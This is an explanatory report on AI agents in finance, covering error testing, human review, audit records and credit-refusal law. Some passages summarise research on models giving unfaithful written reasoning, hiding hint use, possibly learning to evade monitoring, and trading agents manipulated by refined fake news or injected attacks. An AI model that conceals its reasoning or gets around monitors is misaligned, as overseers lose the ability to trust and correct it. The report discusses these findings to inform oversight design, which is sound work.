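An agent that repeats its mistakes is easier to test than an erratic one, because a controller who tries it on old invoices will probably see the mistake before the agent goes live. If she misses it, the errors add up all year. An erratic agent may do less damage to annual profit, but it can pass a test and later fail the same task.

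Errors that cancel out in the profit figure can still mislead readers. If an agent overstates both sales and costs by £3 million, profit is correct but the company looks larger than it is.

Five per cent is not a safe limit in every case either. SEC staff warned in a 1999 bulletin, SAB 99, that a small misstatement can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit or hides a breach of a loan agreement. Benchek and colleagues describe a failure of this sort, in which Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. The amount might be trivial in a large charity's accounts, but the charity could have spent money it had no right to spend.

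Materiality is also a test of whether an error matters to people who read the accounts. It doesn't protect a carpenter who isn't paid or a borrower who is wrongly refused a mortgage.

### A test that could settle the matter

The evidence that agents can work unattended is stronger for routine payments than for closing the books. A matching check can catch most of a payment agent's likely errors, and payment limits can keep the rest fairly small. Many of the serious errors in closing the books are misjudgements that leave the totals in agreement, and the hardest current tests suggest that agents still make them too often to work unattended.

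Even for payments, a company would need a lot of data to show that serious errors are rare. To be 95 per cent confident that they occur in fewer than one payment in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 consecutive payments without a serious error. At 2,000 invoices a month, this would take the furniture maker 15 months, and the vendor would probably replace the model in that time. Several customers of the same vendor could reach that number sooner by combining their records.

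The sample should include attempts at fraud, because an error rate measured on honest documents may not hold when someone tries to deceive the agent. Ren and colleagues describe AutoRedTrader, an experiment that generated fake financial news and refined it based on a trading agent's reactions. About 69 per cent of the fake items reached the agent's decision, and 26.7 per cent changed the trade. A fraudster could refine false invoices in the same way.

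A convincing trial of whether agents can close the books would look more like AccountingBench, with current models and many more companies. For example, 60 companies could each let an agent keep a full set of books for a year, with the automatic checks they would use in practice and no accountant correcting the entries. Their staff would keep a second set from the same documents. Auditors would look for material misstatements in both sets without knowing which was which.

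If the auditors found no material errors in the agents' books, the companies could be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk of one was below about 5 per cent for businesses like theirs. Comparing the agents' books with the staff's would show whether that risk was lower than with staff. If the agents' books contained clearly more material errors, the case for letting those models close the books unattended would fail, however high their average scores.

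The finance chief would also need to predict the agent's errors. If its record from January to June gave a good estimate of how often and how badly it would go wrong from July to December, she could tell an auditor what risk she had accepted and why. If the estimate was badly wrong, a low error rate for the year would be partly luck, and she would have little basis for promising the same result next year.

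## Whether people can supervise agents effectively

If agents make mistakes that automatic checks can't detect, most views of accountability rely on people to find them. This assumes that a person who reviews a machine's work improves it.

Suppose an agent and its automatic checks leave 20 wrong payments a month, and the company adds a manager who approves every payment. The manager is an effective control if the number of wrong payments falls to 5, but the approval is little more than a formality if it falls only to 19.

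### Why it is hard to watch a machine

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people struggle to supervise automated industrial plants. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves operators with the hardest ones. Operators also have to take over when the machine fails, but their skills fade without practice, and they need those skills most when the plant is behaving abnormally.

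Bainbridge added that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens. She also worried that later supervisors of automated plants would lack the experience the first ones had gained by running the plants by hand. The furniture maker's senior clerk learned from years of matching invoices which supplier bills delivery separately, but a clerk who joins after the company adopts the agent may never learn this.

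Supervisors may also accept a machine's output too readily, a tendency called automation bias. A clerk can approve a wrong payment because the agent recommended it, or overlook one because the agent didn't flag it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name in its oversight duties.

### Experiments on loans and hiring

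Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), tested whether people use an algorithm's advice well. They recruited 732 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 40 real borrowers and estimated each borrower's chance of defaulting. They randomly assigned participants to different ways of working with the algorithm and paid them more for better estimates, with 1 as a perfect score.

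| How participants worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Without the algorithm | 0.757 |
| Saw the algorithm's prediction, then learned the true outcome after each loan | 0.779 |
| Saw the algorithm's prediction | 0.802 |
| Made their own estimate, then saw the prediction and could revise | 0.813 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.823 |

Participants predicted more accurately with the algorithm's help than without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. They could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's, and in two of the groups the more confident participants did worse. Explaining the algorithm's predictions did not improve accuracy.

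The participants were members of the public using a fairly simple statistical model, so loan officers supervising a current agent might do better. The participants also had little to contribute, because they saw the same seven facts about each loan as the algorithm. A clerk who can phone the warehouse, by contrast, can get information that the agent may lack.

In a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had taken part in an earlier test. In the banking version, they had received a small sum that tripled in value and chosen how much to repay.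 The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who repaid more.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often. Without AI, they slightly favoured women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI reduced the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

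Gaudeul and colleagues did not attribute this to automation bias. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers concluded that the professionals were reluctant to take a machine's advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion, and overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences.

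Reviewers can trust an agent too much or too little, and either way the company loses if they can't tell the agent's good decisions from its bad ones. Suppose an agent handles 98 per cent of 2,000 invoices correctly, and a manager reverses 100 of its decisions at random. On average, she corrects 2 mistakes and creates 98 new ones.

A human reviewer can also make people more comfortable with a system without making it more accurate. In an online experiment reported in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022), 66 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they delegated the decision fully. Keeping a human in the loop raised that share by 7 percentage points but reduced accuracy.

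None of these experiments tested people who review an agent's finished work, such as a reconciliation with its supporting documents. Choi and Xie's study of accountants is closer to finance work, but it did not test the AI on its own. HIIG, a German institute for internet research, concluded from one case study that human judgement is indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases.

### Policies that require human oversight

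Governments often require human oversight without checking whether it works. Ben Green (2021), who also ran the loan experiment, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. As a result, the policies give false reassurance about faulty algorithms and let the vendors and agencies responsible for those algorithms avoid accountability.

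The second flaw could affect finance too. A vendor can answer doubts about its agent by saying that a manager approves every payment, and the manager may then be blamed for errors she could not realistically have caught. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025).

Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using it. The public would then review and approve the plan. A company has no public vote, but its audit committee could ask the controller for the same evidence, including how many wrong payments her reviewers catch.

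### Three approvals at Citibank

In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Instead, it paid off the whole $894 million loan, which was not due until 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022).

Three people had approved the payment. A contractor in India entered it, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in the United States gave the final approval. In the bank's software, they had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the loan, then divert the principal to an internal account. The diversion needed three settings, but they used only one, which all three believed was enough. An on-screen warning that money would leave the bank did not include the amount.

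Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. The law firm Choate reports that lenders who had received about $385 million returned it, while fund managers acting for other lenders kept more than $500 million. In February 2021 a federal court in New York ruled for the fund managers under "discharge for value", a doctrine that sometimes lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of money it is owed if it did not know about the mistake. An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022, holding that the lenders had been on notice of the mistake and should not receive a "huge windfall".

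Lenders and borrowers have since changed their contracts. Wertman reports in *One wire transfer typo cost Citibank $500 million* that 88 per cent of credit agreements now include clauses on mistaken payments. These clauses make it easier to recover the money but don't help anyone notice the mistake.

The case involved no AI, but it shows why several approvals can catch few more errors than one. If three reviewers each miss one error in ten, and their misses are independent, only one error in 1,000 will get past all three. At Citibank the reviewers shared a misunderstanding, so the second and third approvals added almost no protection.

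The payment was also about 115 times the interest due. Software that compared the two amounts could have blocked the transfer. A warning that staff can dismiss is weaker than a block, as a Citigroup trading error in 2022 also showed.

### How much a company can review

Suppose a bank's agents take 20,000 actions a day, and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take about 670 hours a day, so the bank would need 89 full-time reviewers working seven and a half hours each. The furniture maker has only 2,000 invoices a month, which one clerk could review in 67 hours, less than half her working month.

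Each of the bank's reviewers would see 225 actions a day. If the agents make one mistake in 200 actions, each reviewer would see about one mistake a day. If the agents improve to one in 2,000, they would each see one about every nine working days. Better agents therefore give their reviewers less practice and less reason to stay alert, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

Sampling takes much less time. Reviewing 300 randomly chosen actions takes 10 hours, and if the bank finds no errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. If the error rate were 1 per cent, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300).

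But an error rate just below 1 per cent still means almost 200 errors a day. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she recognises half of them, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below 2 per cent.

The table compares four ways to review the 20,000 actions, assuming that reviewers notice every error in front of them. The last column assumes that one payment that day is disastrously wrong.

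| What the bank reviews | Hours a day | Error rate it can rule out if it finds none | Chance of reviewing the disastrous payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 667 | Any | 100% |
| 300 at random | 10 | 1% or more | 1.5% |
| 3,000 at random | 100 | 0.1% or more | 15% |
| The 200 largest, and 100 of the rest at random | 10 | 3% or more among the rest | 100% if it is one of the 200 largest, otherwise 0.5% |

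A random sample therefore measures common errors well but is likely to miss rare, large ones. If the bank always checks the largest payments, it covers much more of the money in the same 10 hours but learns less about the smaller payments.

Deliberate fraud is harder to find by sampling than accidental errors are. A fraudster makes a false invoice look genuine, so a reviewer may pass it even if it is in the sample. If he knows that staff check everything above £25,000, he can submit an invoice for £24,000. Because he may start tomorrow, a clean sample from last month is little protection against him. Sampling can also miss a harmful pattern of individually reasonable decisions, such as an agent's repeated late payments to self-employed carpenters.

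Baum and colleagues suggest that supervisors spend less of their time watching. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated systems into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the results. Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up, because attention drifts and unusual events start to look normal, so their approach relies more on limits set beforehand and inspection afterwards.

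A manager can ask an employee whether he understands why a task matters and correct him if he doesn't. Baum and colleagues doubt that such a conversation reliably changes how an agent behaves, so a manager delegating to an agent has to put more in writing beforehand.

### How to make review work better

Reed and colleagues write that oversight is meaningful only if reviewers have visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act. An employee who sees only an amount and a supplier's name lacks visibility, and one who has two minutes to review a complicated loan lacks the practical capacity to act.

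Participants in the loan experiment did best when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. Accountants could likewise decide whether work on an industrial saw was a repair or an improvement before they see the agent's answer. This takes longer than approving a finished entry, so it suits the few entries that depend on judgement. It would also keep the accountants' skills in use. Bainbridge similarly recommended that plant operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift.

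Giving people feedback on their decisions needs more care. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment wanted to know whether their decisions had been right, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. But Green and Chen's participants did worse when they learned the outcome after each loan, because many began to predict that a borrower would certainly repay or certainly default. People might learn more from a monthly summary of many cases than from one surprising result.

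A company can also plant errors to measure how well its reviewers catch them. Airport security does this with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. The furniture maker's controller could put 50 false invoices in the approval queue each month and block them from being paid. If her staff catch 30, they catch about 60 per cent of errors like these, although with so few invoices the true figure could be from about 45 to 74 per cent.

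She can then estimate how many real errors the reviewers miss. If they also find 12 real errors that month, there were probably about 20, and they missed about 8. That estimate is too low if real errors are harder to spot than the ones she invented. Still, it is the kind of evidence Green asks for, and the planted errors also give reviewers something to find.

When a rule can describe an error, as it could at Citibank, automatic checks work better than tired reviewers. This frees reviewers for cases where they have information the software lacks. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment similarly saw their value in assessing an applicant's particular situation, but they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

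### AI that monitors AI

A second AI could read all 20,000 actions without getting bored. It could also detect problems that are hard to describe in a rule, such as an email that doesn't sound like the supplier who supposedly sent it.

The evidence from Anthropic's vending machine experiment is mixed. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the improved version had a second agent acting as "CEO", as well as better models and oversight tools. Because all of these changed at once, the experiment can't show how much the second agent helped. The second agent did not prevent the losses at the Wall Street Journal.

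Mercor's AI grader nearly always agrees with experts, which suggests that models can judge accounting work well. But the grader works from a list of requirements, which a monitor checking live payments doesn't have.

Even an accurate monitor can produce a lot of work. Suppose 20 of the bank's 20,000 daily actions are wrong, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of the errors but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the correct actions. It would raise 18 real alerts and about 400 false ones. Reviewing them all would take about 14 hours in total, so the bank would need two reviewers instead of 89, but only one alert in 23 would be real. The reviewers might soon start to dismiss alerts without reading them.

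The monitor can also share the agent's weaknesses, just as the three people at Citibank shared a misunderstanding. If both run on the same model and it misreads an accounting rule, the monitor will probably approve the agent's mistake. A company can reduce this risk by running the monitor on a different model and giving it evidence the agent didn't see, such as the warehouse's own records. Reed and colleagues also warn that training may give agents an incentive to find ways around monitoring to reach their goals.

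Someone must also answer for the monitor. If the controller runs both systems, she is checking her own work. The company could instead make her responsible for the agent and the head of internal audit responsible for the monitor, much as European trading rules require independent risk staff to watch algorithms alongside the trader. If a false invoice got through, the controller would explain the agent's limits, and the head of audit would explain why he chose the monitor's alert threshold. If the company added a third AI to check the monitor, someone would have to answer for that one too.

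The auditor could give a good explanation if he had tested the monitor. He might say that it caught 90 of 100 planted errors, and that a more sensitive setting would have caught two more but doubled the false alarms. He still couldn't say why the monitor passed this particular invoice.

Firms may have a reason not to monitor their agents closely. Reed and colleagues point out that good monitoring creates evidence a regulator can use against the firm, and that a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. The Senior Managers Regime weakens that incentive, because an executive who chose not to monitor will struggle to show that she took reasonable steps.

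### A trial of human review

A convincing experiment would have finance staff review a current agent's work over several months, because a reviewer who is careful at first may be approving everything a few months later. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), a paper on how to design such studies, distinguishes trials in real workplaces from simplified laboratory tasks. It also covers whether a study measured how the effects change with repeated use.

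Suppose 60 companies used the same payment agent with the same automatic checks. Researchers could randomly assign 20 companies to have no further review, 20 to have a manager approve every payment, and 20 to have staff review a sample and the largest payments. They would plant the same kinds of errors in every company and run the trial for six months. They would assign whole companies rather than individual reviewers because reviewers who sit together influence one another.

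The researchers would count the money lost to uncaught errors, the correct payments that reviewers blocked and the hours reviewers spent. If companies with approvers lost much less than companies without them, and still did in the sixth month, the approver role would be a real control. If the losses were about the same, regulators and boards would have little reason to accept a manager's approval as evidence that someone controls the agent. The third group would show whether observers who sample can match approvers at a lower cost.

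This trial works for invoices because the researchers know which ones are wrong. Mortgage refusals are harder to test because a bank rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and people disagree about what a fair decision is. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this makes it hard to establish whether automation bias influenced a reviewer, and that for now expert testimony appears to be the only workable way to prove it. An applicant who believes that an employee merely confirmed the machine's refusal could find this very hard to prove, even if the bank recorded every sign-off.

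## Whether an agent's decisions can be reconstructed

A controller who must answer for a payment she never saw has to find out what the agent did, who authorised it, and why the agent did it. Ordinary software can fully record the first two. The reason is harder to establish because the most detailed account usually comes from the agent itself.

### What auditors need

An auditor who tests a company's controls has to find out whether each one was well designed and whether it worked during the year. American auditing standards rank the ways of doing this by the strength of the evidence they usually produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own.

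To test the furniture maker's three-way match, an auditor might pick 25 payments and compare each invoice with its order and delivery record. This works whether a clerk or an agent made the payments, provided the company kept the documents as they were when each payment was made. If the warehouse later corrected its count from 960 drawer runners to 1,000, a payment that was correct when made would look wrong against the current delivery record.

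An agent's explanation of why it made a payment is a self-report, as a clerk's would be. Ren and colleagues adapt auditors' ranking of evidence to agents and put the agent's own reasoning at the bottom. The firm's logs rank next, followed in ascending order by repeat tests, inspection of the model's internal workings, and confirmation from outsiders such as a bank. The researchers count any record the agent can later rewrite as the agent's own account, however detailed it is.

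Repeating a task to check the result is less useful for agents than for clerks' matching work. In one experiment described by Ren and colleagues, researchers ran agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs across three finance tasks. Frontier models repeated their decisions 50 to 96 per cent of the time. Small models repeated theirs almost perfectly but were only 20 to 42 per cent accurate. An auditor who reruns a frontier agent and gets a different answer therefore can't tell whether the original decision was wrong. She would learn more by checking the documents herself and rerunning the separate software that enforces the payment limits, because that software gives the same answer every time.

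### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. According to a Senate report quoted in a court opinion on law.co, the explanation "gives the applicant a chance to rectify the mistake" when the lender has acted on wrong information. If an agent misreads an applicant's salary, she is unlikely to discover the error unless the lender tells her that income was the problem.

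The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets rules for the reasons lenders give when they deny credit, in Regulation B and its official commentary. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But it must disclose every principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't understand how that reason relates to credit risk.

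A traditional credit scorecard makes a lending decision fairly easy to reconstruct. Suppose a rejected applicant got 20 points for time in her job, where people who just passed averaged 45, and 30 points for savings, where they averaged 35. The lender can name time in her job as the main reason, because she fell furthest short there. An agent that reads her whole file awards no such points. Its log may list every document it opened without showing which one determined the decision. A lender can avoid this difficulty by having the agent collect and check the data while a fixed scorecard makes the decision.

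The CFPB used to explain how this applied to algorithms. In 2022 it told lenders not to use complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). The CFPB (2023) added that a lender could not pick a reason from the sample checklist if that reason did not accurately describe why it had refused.

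The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025 along with dozens of other documents, although it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" (Federal Register, 2025). Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new "Circular 2026-03", but its number and content are so close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 that Liput may have confused the two.

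Lenders still have to give accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, not the circulars. But they may face less federal pressure to do it well, since the CFPB announced in the same notice that it was reducing its enforcement to what the law strictly requires.

By contrast, Colorado will require banks from 1 January 2027 to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A bank can comply only if it keeps the data as it was when the agent used it.

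### The right to an explanation in the EU

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found the customer's credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet would not fully explain the assessment, citing trade secrets.

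The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The company might instead explain how different data would have changed the result. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

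The words "actually applied" rule out explanations made up afterwards because they sound plausible. Before a lender tells an applicant that another €300 a month of income would have changed the result, it should test the altered application on the system that refused her. If that system can give different answers to the same application, one test isn't enough. The lender might run the original and altered applications 100 times each. If refusals fell from 90 to 15, that would be good evidence that income mattered.

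### A record of one payment

None of the supervisory texts that Ren and colleagues examined prescribes a format for an agent's records or explains how an examiner should test an agent's account of its own decisions. American brokers must keep electronic records on storage that nobody can overwrite, or keep an audit trail that can restore an altered original. But neither this rule nor the EU AI Act's logging duty settles whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, the documents it retrieved, the changes to its memory or its written reasoning.

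Ren and colleagues propose that a reviewer should be able to reconstruct a decision from five things: the inputs and their times, the agent's reasoning, the link between the action and its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. None of the trading-agent studies they reviewed recorded more than three.

The furniture maker therefore has to design its own record. The table shows what it might keep for the £11,520 payment for drawer runners.

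| Part of the record | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Pay correct invoices when they are due; the controller approved this wording on 5 January | Settings that the agent can't edit |
| Data seen | Invoice of 21 February for £12,000; order for 1,000 runners at £12; delivery record for 960 | Copies saved when the agent opened them |
| Memory used | "Supplier wants payment in 10 days", stored on 12 February after an email | Log of what the agent stored and read |
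| Model | Name, version and settings in use on 3 March | Vendor's system |
| Tools called | Opened three documents, posted a ledger entry, requested a £480 credit note, submitted a payment | Log kept by separate software |
| Permission relied on | Approved supplier, below £25,000, difference below 5 per cent; all checks passed at 02:14 | Payment-limit software |
| Human intervention | None | Approval system |
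| Stated reason | "Delivery was 4 per cent short, so I paid for 960 runners. Payment is due today." | The agent |
| Outcome | £11,520 left the company's account on 3 March | Bank statement |

Suppose the supplier's contract allows 30 days for payment. The company owed the money, but the agent paid it on 3 March instead of 23 March. An auditor who saw only the stated reason would think the invoice was due. The memory entry shows that the agent probably paid early because it accepted an email without checking the contract. The controller can then find every other payment made after the agent read that entry, without reviewing the rest. Ren and colleagues recommend this kind of tracing.

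In tests cited by Ren and colleagues, permission checks worked better outside the agent than in its prompt. An agent that could act directly accepted all 36 attacks, and one with the rules written into its prompt accepted 20. When separate software checked each proposed action and issued a single-use permission for it, none of the attacks succeeded, and all 8 legitimate actions still went through.

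At 5 megabytes per invoice, records of the company's 24,000 invoices a year would take up 120 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Interpreting the records can be harder, especially if several agents share the work. On one benchmark of failures by teams of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time but the decisive step only 14.2 per cent.

### The agent's own explanation

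A log can record every action an agent takes, but the agent's stated reasons for those actions are more text generated by the same model. Several experiments have tested whether such stated reasons reflect what produced the model's answers.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The researchers also trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose them on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in most of the settings its reasoning mentioned the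 hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

Those hints were artificial, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues used ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, and separately asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both and argued persuasively each time, which suggests that they had settled on the answer before reasoning. GPT-4o-mini did something like this on 13 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

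Newer models may be more or less candid than these. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) tested a current commercial model by having it decide 32 invented financial cases repeatedly. The model's written record contained the same figures and possible actions every time in only 8 of the cases. Han's comparison was crude, and different wording can describe the same reasoning, but an auditor who reads one of these records can't assume it shows the only way the model reaches that decision.

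Ren and colleagues cite a study that found a similar problem in financial classification, where models' explanations of which inputs mattered did not match what drove their answers. That would be a serious fault in a lender's agent, because the applicant is entitled to know the factors the lender actually considered.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had much more trouble hiding their intentions from a monitor when the task was too hard to do without reasoning in writing. A reviewer can use the text as a lead if she then checks it against the log. In the payment record, for example, she would see "due today" and check the contract.

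### When the model has changed

Han argues that the more authority a firm gives an agent, the more evidence it has to keep. He distinguishes agents that assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. An officer who refuses a loan after an agent summarises the application can give her reasons, but if the agent refuses the loan, the bank has to be able to explain the refusal without her. When a firm has kept less evidence than it needs, Han calls the shortfall a "Verifiability Gap", and he recommends that a firm which can't close the gap give its agent less authority.

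He demonstrated the problem with two versions of a simple credit model, trained on real applications for home-equity credit. The newer version had a third more training data and was otherwise the same. On 1,937 other applications, the two were almost equally accurate, but they decided 23 cases differently. One applicant had a risk score of 0.5580 under the old version, just above the 0.55 threshold for refusing credit. The new version gave her a score of 0.5488 and referred her application to a person.

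A bank that had kept only the new version could not reproduce its decision to refuse her, and any explanation from that version would describe a decision the bank never made. Han reran her case on the old version, and it refused her again. He could then change one fact at a time and confirm that the stated reasons had affected the decision.

A bank can store a simple model like this on its own computers, but it usually can't store a model that another company hosts. Han ran his 32 invented cases through four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus that came out over 185 days. The second release made the same decisions as the first, but after that only 29 of the 32 decisions matched, and every changed decision was more cautious. Anthropic had also withdrawn a setting that makes answers more repeatable. Regulation B requires lenders to keep the records of a consumer application for 25 months, and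 if releases continued at the same pace, about a dozen more would appear in that time.

Thirty-two cases are too few to estimate how often decisions change, but they show that a bank can't guarantee it will be able to rerun a decision just by keeping its own records. The bank could negotiate access to old versions of the model, run a model on its own computers, or leave the final decision to a scorecard.

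A repeatable decision can still be a bad one. In another of Han's tests, a small model reproduced its output word for word on 32 real credit applications, but it approved all of them, including 12 that the old credit model had refused.

The furniture maker has less need to rerun its agent, because its documents and the controller's written limits would justify the £11,520 payment even if the model no longer existed.

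### Refusals that look fair one at a time

A lender could keep a perfect record of every refusal and still miss discrimination that appears only across many of them. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes a simulation of this at Santander's AI laboratory, with 200 credit agents and two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. One group had short credit histories, so the agents were less certain about those applicants and marked them down for that uncertainty.

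For example, suppose two applicants deserve a score of 0.6 and the pass mark is 0.45. The agent subtracts 0.3 times its uncertainty from each score. Its uncertainty is 0.30 for the applicant with a long history and 0.65 for the other, so their adjusted scores are 0.51 and about 0.41, and only the first gets the loan.

In a simulation by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, every agent passed its own fairness check, which required it to treat applicants with the same adjusted score alike. But the agents responded to the same signal about loan losses by becoming more cautious, and the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. When the researchers added a monitor that tracked the overall gap and reduced the most cautious agents' authority, the gap stayed at about 5 points. The monitor had immediate and perfect information, which a real bank would not have,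 and the simulation can't show how large such gaps are in actual lending.

In this example, "short credit history" would be a true reason for each refusal. Someone would notice the pattern only by comparing approval rates between groups. The bank therefore needs a person who is accountable for the results as a whole and has the records to make that comparison.

American lenders now have less legal reason to check their decisions for discriminatory effects. A CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to the law firm Cooley's page *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)*. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a policy's discriminatory effects even if they were unintended. The National Fair Housing Alliance has challenged the rule in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). In Britain, the Equality Act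 still prohibits practices that put people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage, unless the lender can justify them.

### Human reasons are also reconstructed

Defenders of agents can reply that people also work out their reasons after deciding. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. The participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many who missed a swap explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected.

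A clerk who says she paid a supplier because he sounded genuine may be as mistaken about her reasons as an agent. The law has never required her to understand them perfectly. When a loan officer refuses credit using her own judgement, the CFPB requires the stated reasons to relate to the factors in the applicant's record that she "actually reviewed". A good log of the documents an agent opened is probably better evidence of what it reviewed than an officer's memory is of what she did.

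It would be unfair to reject agents merely because nobody can be certain of their reasons, since the same is true of people. But this similarity does not make an agent's explanation reliable. Auditors have reason to check both kinds of explanation against the documents, as they already do with people's.

The clerk can also answer questions about the decision later, whereas an agent may have no memory of it, and a different model may be producing the agent's explanation a year later.

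A company that has kept the model and the data can rerun an agent's decision on an invoice 100 times, changing one detail each time. It can't repeat a clerk's decision under the original conditions, so it may understand the agent's decision better than it could a clerk's. But a bank that lets a hosted model refuse mortgages, and keeps only the result and a paragraph of explanation, can neither question the decision-maker nor repeat the decision.

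## Who was held to account when automated finance failed

Long before AI agents, financial firms let software act on a large scale without a person approving each step. Three of the best-documented failures happened at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012, the British bank TSB in 2018, and Citigroup's London investment bank in 2022. All three firms paid fines, and a regulator also fined one of TSB's executives.

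### Knight Capital's forgotten code

In 2012 Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, ran on eight servers. When Knight installed new code in late July, a technician missed one of the servers.

The eighth server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight accidentally disabled that safeguard in 2005 while moving part of the code, and never retested the function. On the morning of 1 August, the server therefore kept sending orders that customers no longer needed.

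In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Staff had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that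 worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

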